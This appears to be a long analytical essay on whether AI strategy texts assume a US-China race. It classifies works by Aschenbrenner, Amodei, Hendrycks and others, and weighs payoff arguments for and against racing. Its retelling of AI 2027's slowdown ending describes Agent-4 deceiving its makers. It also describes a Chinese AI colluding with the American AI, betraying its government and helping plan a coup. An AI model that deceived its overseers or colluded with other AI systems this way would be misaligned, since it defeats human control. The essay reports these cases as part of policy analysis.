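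The two-year lead was an aim, and the United States does not have it. Aschenbrenner himself thought China could catch up by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. In 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months, so a six-month pause would leave little or none of it. The much larger American advantage in compute might win back some of that time, depending on how quickly the extra chips could produce better models.

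The timing of the offer is also dangerous, because a government that expects to hear terms only after it has lost has good reason to act earlier. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner predicts that states will be tempted to disable each other's data centres before one of them gains a permanent lead. He hopes the offer would prevent a last-ditch attack, but it would come after the temptation to attack had peaked.

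He cites the nuclear precedent, in which the United States offered help with civilian technology to countries that gave up the bomb. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly bound states without nuclear weapons, and China's position in AI is more like the Soviet Union's, which kept its nuclear weapons.

### Amodei and the coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about what people could gain from AI. He suggests AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and so prevent or cure most diseases. He also hopes for rapid economic growth in poor countries and better treatments for mental illness.

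None of those benefits requires one country to be ahead. A cancer drug works whoever discovers it, though slower development would delay it. The lead matters in the essay's section on peace and government. Amodei thinks AI will favour health by itself but sees no strong reason to think it will do the same for democracy, so he wants democracies to act together to secure that outcome.

They would protect their supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting advantage, even if it was temporary, to pursue what he calls "robust military superiority" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). They would also share AI's benefits with any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest.

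Amodei's plan differs from Aschenbrenner's mainly in whom the leader approaches first. Amodei would use the benefits of AI to recruit other countries throughout, while Aschenbrenner would hold back his offer until victory is certain. The two plans are much the same for China, which in both has to give up competing when it is in a weak position. Export controls limit what China can build in the meantime, but it hasn't agreed to anything.

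*Machines of Loving Grace* assumes a race when it discusses politics, but not when it discusses medicine. Its coalition of democracies has to scale up quickly to stay ahead, and Amodei sets out no rules in the essay for how companies within the coalition should compete. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argued that this strategy was against American security interests, whatever one thinks of US and Chinese politics.

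Amodei's company has kept the premise. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* sets out two scenarios for the United States and China, and its summary opens with the claim that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". In the bad scenario, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. By November 2026 Amodei had come to favor a managed race, but he still wanted democracies to stay ahead.

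### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes using the threat of the attacks that Aschenbrenner feared as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state would sabotage a rival's project before it could gain a decisive advantage, and that because every state knows this, none can safely try to dominate the others.

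Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage a rival's training run. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. They think states are already in this position, because a large AI project is fairly easy to damage.

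The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state has to strike first, while its rival is still building. That is closer to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, or to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran around 2010. Neither attack ended the programme it targeted, and after the 1981 bombing Iraq continued in greater secrecy.

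Whether a state will strike depends on what it expects to lose by waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project will bring dominance if left alone, *r* the fraction of that chance which sabotage would remove, *L* the loss from being dominated, and *C* the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. A state that compares only these will attack when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Take *L* as 100 and *C* as 15, purely for illustration:

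| Situation | *r* | *C* | The state attacks once *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres are exposed | 0.6 | 15 | 25% |
| The rival has hardened its data centres | 0.2 | 15 | 75% |
| Sabotage is cheap and hard to trace | 0.6 | 3 | 5% |

If data centres are hardened, the threat of sabotage becomes serious only when the rival has probably almost succeeded. But if sabotage is easy and deniable, states would attack projects that were nowhere near dominance, and companies might face constant interference with ordinary work. Deterrence is stable only between these extremes, and both sides have reasons to leave that range, since each wants safer data centres and better ways to attack the other's.

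The threat also depends on each side knowing roughly what *p* is. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not how good its models are. A breakthrough in algorithms might raise *p* from 5% to 50% without any change visible to outsiders. If AI then improved itself within a few months, the rival might notice too late. A state could also overestimate *p* and bomb a data centre that was training a weather model.

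Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest remedies: states could make clear in advance how they would escalate, put large data centres far from cities, and let one another see more of what they are doing. They also oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, because China would probably detect it and respond.

On the first of the four questions, MAIM is the opposite of Aschenbrenner's plan because it treats a large lead as dangerous rather than safe. Competition continues at full speed until the point where sabotage becomes likely, and the strategy has a part devoted to competitiveness, alongside one on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Beyond that point, fear of sabotage determines how fast states move. Because a state that goes too far faces sabotage, *Superintelligence Strategy* has a more definite response to a breach than most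 of the other texts, but that response could start a war.

This scenario is closest to a managed race, but that label is doubtful because a threat rather than a rule restrains the rivals, and nobody has agreed exactly where the limit lies. The arrangement could still help diplomacy, because two governments that each believed the other could stop them from winning would have less to lose by negotiating a limit.

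### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Its plot depends on whether a committee of company and government officials decides, in the autumn of 2027, to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model. Agent-4 does AI research better than any person, but a leaked memo reveals signs that it has been deceiving its makers. DeepCent, the Chinese company, is about two months behind, having started from an American model that Chinese spies stole earlier in the year.

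If they carry on, the story leads to its other ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. In the slowdown ending they restrict it, and events then run as follows:

1. **November 2027.** OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, and brings in outside safety researchers. They question the copies separately and find proof that Agent-4 has been hiding its real aims. The company shuts it down and goes back to weaker models.
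2. **The following weeks.** Most of the American lead has gone. The government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry in an emergency, to transfer other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from about 20% to 50%, while all of China has roughly 12%.
3. **January to April 2028.** OpenBrain builds a new series of models, starting with one that reasons in plain English so that people can check its thinking. The fourth in the series, Safer-4, is a superintelligence that does what its overseers want.
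4. **June 2028.** DeepCent has not paused, because it has less compute and cannot afford to fall further behind. Its own superintelligence secretly has other aims.
5. **July 2028.** The two governments negotiate, each with its AI as adviser. The Chinese system knows that it is weaker, and makes a private bargain with the American one for a share of the resources of space. It betrays the government it is supposed to serve.
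6. **August 2028.** Both countries begin to convert their chip factories, step by step and in parallel, so that new chips will run only AI that the treaty allows.
7. **Around 2030.** Protests in China turn into a bloodless coup, which the AIs on both sides have planned for years. Most countries join a world government that the United States effectively controls.

The American lead helps in a different way at each stage. The two months give the committee time to investigate without China overtaking immediately. Once that time is used up, OpenBrain's advantage in compute lets it start again with a safer but weaker design and still reach a trustworthy superintelligence first. In July, the American AI uses its greater strength to get the Chinese AI to accept a deal.

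If DeepCent instead had as much compute as OpenBrain, the Americans could not regain the lead they lost by shutting down Agent-4, and an AI that nobody controlled might be the strongest in the world by spring. Much the same would happen if making a safe model took a year rather than a few months. The good ending therefore requires both an American advantage and a quick solution to a very hard technical problem.

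The deal with China comes about eight months after the decision to slow down and three months after the United States has a superintelligence, too late to slow the work that produced it. Until July 2028 only American companies are under restraint, and this delays superintelligence by only a few months compared with the other ending. The government ends competition among American companies by giving their compute to one of them, but the race with China continues.

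After the deal, the Chinese government falls when its own AI betrays it with the American AI's help. In the story this spreads democracy, but a Chinese official who read it would learn that a treaty negotiated from weakness could bring down the state. That would give China a reason to reject such an offer, or to strike before it comes.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not recommend many of the actions in this ending. They presented it as their best guess at how people might muddle through with luck and a late recognition of the danger, and they considered its technical assumptions optimistic. So although the story assumes a race, that assumption can't safely be attributed to its writers, some of whom later worked on the agreed slowdown in *AI 2040*.

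### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, is at the other extreme from *AI 2027* and does not mention China, rival companies or an arms race. Altman describes a decade in which AI makes intelligence and energy abundant and people adapt to each new advance.

Altman expects feedback loops to keep technological progress accelerating. AI helps scientists do research, including research on AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money that AI earns pays for more data centres. Robots may eventually run the mines, lorries and factories needed to make more robots. He does not consider that anyone might choose to slow this progress.

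He suggests that developers first solve the alignment problem, by which he means reliably getting AI to act on what people collectively want over the long term. Then they would make superintelligence cheap, widely available, and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". This plan does not require any side to win, and he sees concentrated power as a danger.

But something has to enforce the order of the steps. If alignment takes five years and superintelligence takes two, developers would have to wait three years, and Altman does not explain who would make them. Society would decide on "broad bounds" for users, which would limit how people use AI, not how fast companies build it. He proposes no binding rules for developers, so they would have nothing to breach.

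This could be a race assumption, because the plan depends on nobody holding back and Altman runs one of the competing companies. He may also be assuming only that technical progress will be fast, whether or not anyone fears a rival. The essay does not settle which reading is right, but it leaves competition out of its optimistic future and still allows no room for slower progress.

### Tool AI and the problem of general agents

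In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on ambitious technologies, published two scenarios meant to offer alternatives to a race to AGI. One follows Buterin's d/acc. In the other, called Tool AI, people get most of what they want from AI through powerful but limited systems that stay under human direction, such as programs that design drugs or help run a power grid.

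Unlike such a tool, a general agent can pursue goals across many fields with little supervision. Developers in the Tool AI scenario are technically able to build general agents, but they hold back because society has decided it prefers systems people can control and has set its rules and incentives accordingly. The scenario is more persuasive about why people might like this future than about how rival states would come to accept it.

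That gap matters because a programmer can easily turn a capable model that only answers questions into an agent by giving it access to other software and feeding each answer back as the basis for the next step. A rule against general agents would therefore have to cover what people do with a model after training as well as how they train it, and inspectors would find what happens after training much harder to detect.

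Breaking the rule would also bring a large advantage in speed. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the AI needs one second for each step, and a person needs a minute to approve each one. The task takes about 102 minutes with approval at every step and less than two minutes without it. A company might accept the slower system for designing a bridge, but a general who expected the enemy to use the faster one would be reluctant.

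The kind of liability Buterin proposed could push companies to build tools instead of agents, because they would have to pay for harm their agents caused. He admitted that it would not constrain armed forces and others who are effectively above the law. Rivals might still accept a limit on agents if each feared losing control of its own. The race could then become a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

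By mid-2025, developers would also have had to give up agents they already had. Altman wrote that June that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived that year. That makes agents harder to give up than mirror bacteria, which nobody could make yet. Agents are also harder to count than battleships.

The Tool AI scenario doesn't depend on any country being ahead, and it replaces the race for general AI instead of managing it. It comes closest to a halt on one kind of AI while other kinds keep improving. That classification is doubtful because a halt has to bind everyone, and how China or America would come to agree is the least developed part of the scenario.

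Foresight's d/acc scenario is even harder to classify. In it, many groups build AI and share it widely, and better defences keep any of them from doing too much harm. The groups still compete in some way, but none of them has to win. The outcome depends on power staying spread out, and Buterin's own doubts about a balance among many AIs apply here. If one system improved itself much faster than the rest, defences designed for systems of similar power might fail.

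### Two studies that leave the race open

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for advanced AI without committing to one. In "Arms race" the great powers compete to build the strongest systems, and in "Diplomacy" they work together to control them. The other three are "Take-off", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, "Big AI", in which a few companies dominate, and "Plateau", in which progress slows without anyone restraining it.

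Treating competition as a variable changes which preparations look worthwhile. For example, if there is a one in ten chance that rivals will accept a limit, research on how to inspect chips is worth funding as long as its benefits under a limit would be more than ten times its cost. Better security for AI models would be useful either way, since it protects a lead during a race and stops thieves from undermining an agreement.

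The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves less open than the Brussels study. It treats global cooperation as uncertain but expects competition between the United States and China to continue. British officials have some reason to plan this way, since their government cannot end that competition by itself. Neither study gets a single classification, because the answers to the four questions vary by scenario and not all the scenarios are optimistic.

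The classifications below use the closest available term, and "doubtful" marks those that the text leaves open to dispute.

| Text | Who wrote it | What sets the pace | Whom it binds | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *My techno-optimism*, 2023 | Vitalik Buterin | Competition, with defences sped up | Nobody | Race assumption (doubtful) |
| *d/acc*, 2025 | Vitalik Buterin | Competition until an emergency, then three international bodies | Every user of the controlled chips | Agreed slowdown, held in reserve (doubtful) |
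| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | The race with China | American companies; China once it has lost | Race assumption |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Dario Amodei | Democracies' effort to stay ahead | No rival by consent; export controls restrict adversaries | Race assumption |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | Competition, up to the point where rivals would attack | Any state with a project that others can damage | Managed race (doubtful) |
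| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | How close China is | American companies; China after the US has superintelligence | Race assumption |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, 2025 | Altman | AI's contribution to research and industry | No developer | Race assumption (doubtful) |
| Tool AI, 2025 | Foresight Institute | Society's choice of tools over general agents | Developers of general agents; unclear for rival states | Halt on one kind of AI (doubtful) |
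| d/acc scenario, 2025 | Foresight Institute | Many developers, with strong defences | No rival in particular | No clear fit (doubtful) |
| Five scenarios, 2025 | Centre for Future Generations | Differs by scenario | Differs by scenario | Competition is a variable |
| *AI Scenarios 2030*, 2026 | Government Office for Science | Differs by scenario, but competition probably continues | Differs by scenario | Competition is a variable, though expected to last |

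## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether racing is necessary

Five of the eleven texts in that table assume a race, though two do so with doubts. Their writers had reasons for this assumption, and some also had something to gain from it. In 2025 and 2026 several researchers challenged those reasons, and some argued that the United States and China were not yet racing to superintelligence.

### Reasons to take the race as given

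*AI 2027* is a forecast of what companies and governments will probably do. They were already competing when Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it, so leaving out a race would have required explaining why they stopped. That is a good reason to include a race in a forecast, but it doesn't show that governments have no alternative.

Planners also have no authority over a rival country's companies, so an American official cannot write rules for companies in Hangzhou as they can for those in California. But governments can negotiate with their rivals, as the naval powers did in 1922. Planners therefore have reason to prepare for a rival to refuse a deal, but not to assume that it will.

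A third reason is the fear that coming second would be ruinous. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states fear certain defeat and the loss of their sovereignty more than a likely catastrophe. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has applied similar reasoning to AI in weapons and other military systems. Lawfare quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

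Finally, a rival might promise to slow down and then cheat. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about much else in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

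Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would have a commercial reason to join because governments might pay more for compliant systems and shut out other suppliers. The cartel could make military AI easier to limit, but it would not slow civilian AI development, where most work on superintelligence takes place.

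### Incentives to talk of a race

Some of the people who describe a race would gain from the policies they think it requires. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects what AI companies told the US government in March 2025, as it prepared a national AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic supported the aim of maintaining American dominance and wanted the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly.

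Technology companies had already used the argument for other purposes. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Writers who want to influence Washington have a different incentive. Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025 by saying that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". Officials with that goal are more likely to read a plan for beating China than one that needs China's consent, and they can carry out the first plan themselves.

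There is little evidence that these incentives changed what anyone wrote. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) accuses AI companies, defence contractors and military purchasing offices of exaggerating both AGI and the foreign threat. He shows that they could benefit from exaggerating, but not that they disbelieved what they said. He also thinks AI companies support safety regulation because it would burden smaller competitors, while Abiri thinks they cite China to escape regulation. Both may be right about different companies or laws, but if self-interest can explain both supporting and opposing regulation, it does little to explain why a company chose one over the other.

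Altman's history also suggests that people can believe in a race before they have a stake in it. Seven months before he and Musk founded OpenAI, he told Musk that nobody could stop AI, so he may have started the company because he already believed in a race.

Better evidence would be a change of message that followed a change in interests and had no other explanation. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) comes closest to providing it. It describes how, over about two years, leading AI companies and their investors went from stressing benefits for all humanity to presenting AI as a contest that one side must lose. But AI also improved greatly over the same period and China's developers became more capable, so the companies' leaders could have sincerely changed their minds.

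Motives would not settle the argument in any case. A hostile reader could question Abiri's motives because he teaches at Peking University, but that evidence would be just as weak.

### The case for racing as a chain

*Against racing to AGI*, which Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum published in July 2025, sets out the case for racing in order to reject it. They count a state as racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else, which is a stricter test than going somewhat faster out of fear. In their account, the case rests on four premises:

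1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. A state that controlled AGI while its rivals did not would have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

The case for racing also depends on winning being better than the best deal a state could get. Otherwise, even a state that accepted all four premises should try to negotiate first.

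Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the first premise. Lindsay disputes it, and in November 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2041 at "approximately zero". That position has become much harder to defend, because METR found that the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026.

The premise that AGI is near makes the cases for and against racing urgent. If AGI were decades away, a state could wait and see what its rivals did, and there would be more time to make AGI safe.

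### Whether a small lead could become decisive

The second premise depends on an explanation of how a lead of a few months could let one country dominate another that has nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the usual one. In this account, AI takes over the research that improves AI, so the leader speeds up and the gap widens. The leader's AI then designs new weapons, better missile defences and the factories to build them in huge numbers. Eventually the leader can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, and can stop anyone else from building a competing AI.

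Suppose the United States is four months ahead when its AI begins to do research ten times as fast as before. By the time China reaches the same point, the American lead will have grown to 40 months of research at the old speed. But China will still be only four months behind on the calendar and will soon speed up as well. To dominate China, the United States would have to turn its better AI into working weapons, and use them or threaten to, before China's AI could help it respond.

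Spies could shrink this window. If they copied the American model one month after the speed-up began, China would be ten months' work behind instead of 40. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security was generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop the most determined states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, points out that staff can make mistakes, take bribes or change their loyalties, so a secret government project might help the country it was meant to beat.

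Rivals can catch up without stealing anything. They can train their own models on a better model's answers, which is cheaper than making the original discoveries. A state that is falling behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state with very advanced AI might dominate a country that had only today's systems, but not one that was a single step behind. If each step is a numbered level, a state might need to reach level 30 while its rival was still at level 15 to dominate it.

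In an investor document cited by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close together. This counts against the prediction so far but does not refute it, because AI had only just begun to do much of the research.

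James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence. A state would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once, with no chance to rehearse the attack. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would face similar problems. On this view, a state could be far richer and better armed than a nuclear rival and still not dare to invade it.

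Fearon's argument is strong for the first years after AGI, when a leader would still need time to build things, but it is harder to apply to a superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a reason to doubt confident answers in either direction, including the one that the case for racing requires.

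The belief that AI can give a decisive advantage can make a race dangerous even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. A government might attack first if it feared its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it, even if no such power was possible.

### Whether winning is better than a deal

A race can leave the United States ahead of China but worse off than if neither country had raced. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates the claim that racing would put the United States ahead from the claim that racing would make it better off, because advocates of racing often argue for the first and then assume the second.

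Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the winner of an AI race would face at least five dangers: an AI with the wrong goals could take over, someone could misuse an AI that worked as intended, a rival could start a war to prevent its own defeat, a series of rapid changes could overwhelm society, and people could gradually hand control to AI because everyone else was doing so. Solving alignment would remove only the risk of takeover. For example, if each danger had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19%.

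Racing would also make alignment harder. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Much of their work is testing models for dangerous behaviour, which helps little if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.

Advocates reply that safety research benefits from more advanced models, which is the argument Grace was least certain about, and that better AI can do some of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this but point out that legislation, diplomacy and public debate cannot speed up in the same way.

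They express their argument as a series of changes to one country's payoffs:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the extra risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

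They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, not their size. The table still shows the argument's weakest point, which is that the first two changes do not make holding back the better choice. In the third row, a country that races does just as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Only the last change turns the contest into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

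The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how good a deal would be. If the numbers in the last row were exact, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely governments are to reach such a deal.

They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest and that states should pursue cooperation. They are undecided about deterrence by sabotage, which might gain time but could also start a war. They take no position on what a country should do if it knew its rival would race whatever happened. They think no country can know this, because each can influence what the other does. A firm believer in the race would say China's record shows that it will race regardless, so the disagreement is over the fourth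 premise.

Rendall and colleagues discuss three risks. The first two, that the United States might lose or might provoke a war, would be familiar from any arms race. The third is that nobody would control the AI that won. They doubt that either country would lightly attack a nuclear power over data centres, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

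Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten this period, whoever wins. But racing gives states a reason to hide their work, and if they did, they would get through the period faster but know even less about each other. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves.

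Rivals can cooperate in some ways without a treaty. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for aligning AI for the same reason. Sharing these methods could make a race less dangerous but would not slow it, and a method for controlling AI might also make the AI more useful to a rival's army.

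### Where the story of a race with China came from

In 2018, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the rhetoric of an AI race. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) went further by examining the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently. He concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public statements or in the investment outsiders could see. He accepts that AI could one day give a country a lasting lead, but disputes that China is racing to get one.

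Some of the ideas behind the race story came from people worried about AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how AI alignment and security researchers helped popularise the idea of advanced computing as a chokepoint, a resource one country could deny to another. The idea later reached officials in the Biden administration, who restricted China's access to chips. The researchers had wanted to control a dangerous technology, but restricting chips could also help a country win the race.

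Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Jack Snyder's broader explanation that, in past rivalries, groups with privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies fit this description, since they know more than officials about how good their models are. If Snyder's explanation applies, whether rivalry between two powerful states leads to an arms race depends partly on which groups persuade the government. A government that listened to others, or had its own experts, might choose differently.

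Race talk matters most in practice as an argument against regulation. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

- **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow developers down.** Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
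- **Extra speed brings more security than the missing rules would have.** Abiri replies that unregulated AI would help enemies to spread propaganda and terrorists to make biological weapons, and could end with AI that nobody controls.

Abiri takes the narrowing gap to show that leads are not worth much sacrifice, but an advocate of racing would take it as proof that China is close behind and the United States has no time to spare. The claim that rules need not slow developers relies mainly on research about environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI. The claim is also of limited use to people who want to slow AI down, because a rule that delays no one cannot give them more time.

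Abiri's strongest reply is about security. Testing whether a model will help someone make biological weapons, for instance, protects Americans even if China has no such test, and may delay a developer by only days or weeks.

The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), disputes that American officials exaggerate the threat, and complains that they have been too slow to recognise China's ambitions to change the international order. It notes that President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, mentions China only twice. American leaders may therefore be using the language of a race partly to promote industry at home, and not mainly because they have studied what China is doing.

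### What is known about China's aims

China competes in AI. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told party leaders that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged party leaders to master advanced chips and basic software. That year a computer scientist wrote in the Communist Party's newspaper that AI was a commanding height in the competition among major powers. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, and one scholar whom Abiri cites thinks this lenient approach could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

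None of this shows that China is trying to build superintelligence first. In his 2025 speech, Xi emphasised practical applications and orderly development, and warned of "unprecedented risks". The 2023 rules still required security assessments and political controls on what AI could say. A government can want better factories, politically compliant chatbots and its own supply of chips without expecting the balance of power to depend on a single AI system.

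Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Amadori and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba called AGI the company's main objective. Alibaba's goal is not state policy, but American companies also announced this goal before their government talked of a race. If Chinese companies come close to AGI, their government may take more interest in who gets there first.

Spending on compute is mixed evidence of whether China is racing to superintelligence. According to Foreign Affairs, American companies hold roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. A country determined to reach superintelligence first would probably want more than a tenth. But American export controls have kept China from buying many of the best chips, so its small share may reflect what it could get rather than what it wanted. The small gap in performance also shows that Chinese developers can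 get similar results with less compute.

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three further reasons to think that no race to AGI was under way. Governments had invested little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and developers let anyone download many leading models. The last reason is stronger for China, whose companies released many such models, but a company may release a model to win foreign users and still keep its best work secret.

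In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They saw less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and noted that the United States had not raced consistently either, since it had allowed the sale of some powerful chips to China. The following month, in its account of talks with Trump, China called for AI to stay under human control. Such public statements are weak evidence, because a state racing in secret would also have reason to make them.

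As Abiri acknowledges, outsiders cannot see the Chinese government's private deliberations and have to infer its aims from speeches and rule changes. The best reading of the public evidence is that China wants to be a leading AI power and to depend less on American technology, but has not organised its economy or research around reaching superintelligence first. This judgement applies to late 2026 and could quickly become outdated. Outsiders might not be able to detect a secret project until it was well advanced.

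### Competition that needs no foreign rival

American companies would still race one another if China had no AI industry. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls their race "barely controlled", like the one between the superpowers. OpenAI could worry that Google will release a better model next month even if it did not fear Beijing. Disproving the story about China would therefore not stop the companies from racing.

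The US government could bind every American developer by law, but opponents of such a law rely heavily on the claim that China would take advantage of it. If officials stopped believing this claim, they would face one less obstacle to stopping the companies' race and could treat it as an ordinary problem of regulation.

Military competition is also real, but it is narrower than a race to superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, though they agree it could include an arms race in military applications. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget, and that the two countries are competing to adopt AI rather than to outspend each other on it. That figure excludes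 the far larger sums private companies spend, and armed forces can use what those companies build.

A country can respond to military AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to change what makes a country powerful in war, and wants the United States and Europe to reverse the decline of their defence industries. Drones, air defences and secure networks would still be useful to the United States and Europe under an agreement to slow the most advanced AI.

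### How belief in a race can create one

A government that believes it is in a race may restrict exports, fund a national project or announce that it intends to dominate. Its rival sees these steps but cannot tell whether they are defensive, so it speeds up its own work to be safe. The first government then sees the rival speeding up and concludes that it was right about the race.

This can happen even if both would rather hold back. If we take the last row of the payoff table literally, each country holds back when it is at least one-third sure that the other will. Suppose both start out 60% sure. A speech in Washington about winning the race lowers China's confidence to 30%, so China starts to race. Once the United States sees this, its confidence falls close to zero and it races too. Each now gets 1 instead of 5, although neither has changed its aims.

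The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows part of this process. *Are you really in a race?* recounts how Americans campaigned for a rapid build-up of long-range missiles because they mistakenly thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States went on to build about a thousand, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had built even more. The American build-up was probably one cause of the Soviet one, but Soviet leaders had other reasons, including their humiliation over Cuba, so nobody can say how many missiles they would have built otherwise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that does not match the threat a state faces.

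The opposite mistake, holding back while a rival races, can also do harm. After the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its programme. People who favour racing think holding back while China races would be worse than racing when China is not, and their critics think the reverse. In the first row of the payoff table, a country loses 2 points by wrongly holding back and gains 1 by racing unnecessarily. In the last row, it loses 1 point by wrongly holding back and 2 by racing unnecessarily. Two advisers who agree on the chance that China is racing could therefore still give opposite advice.

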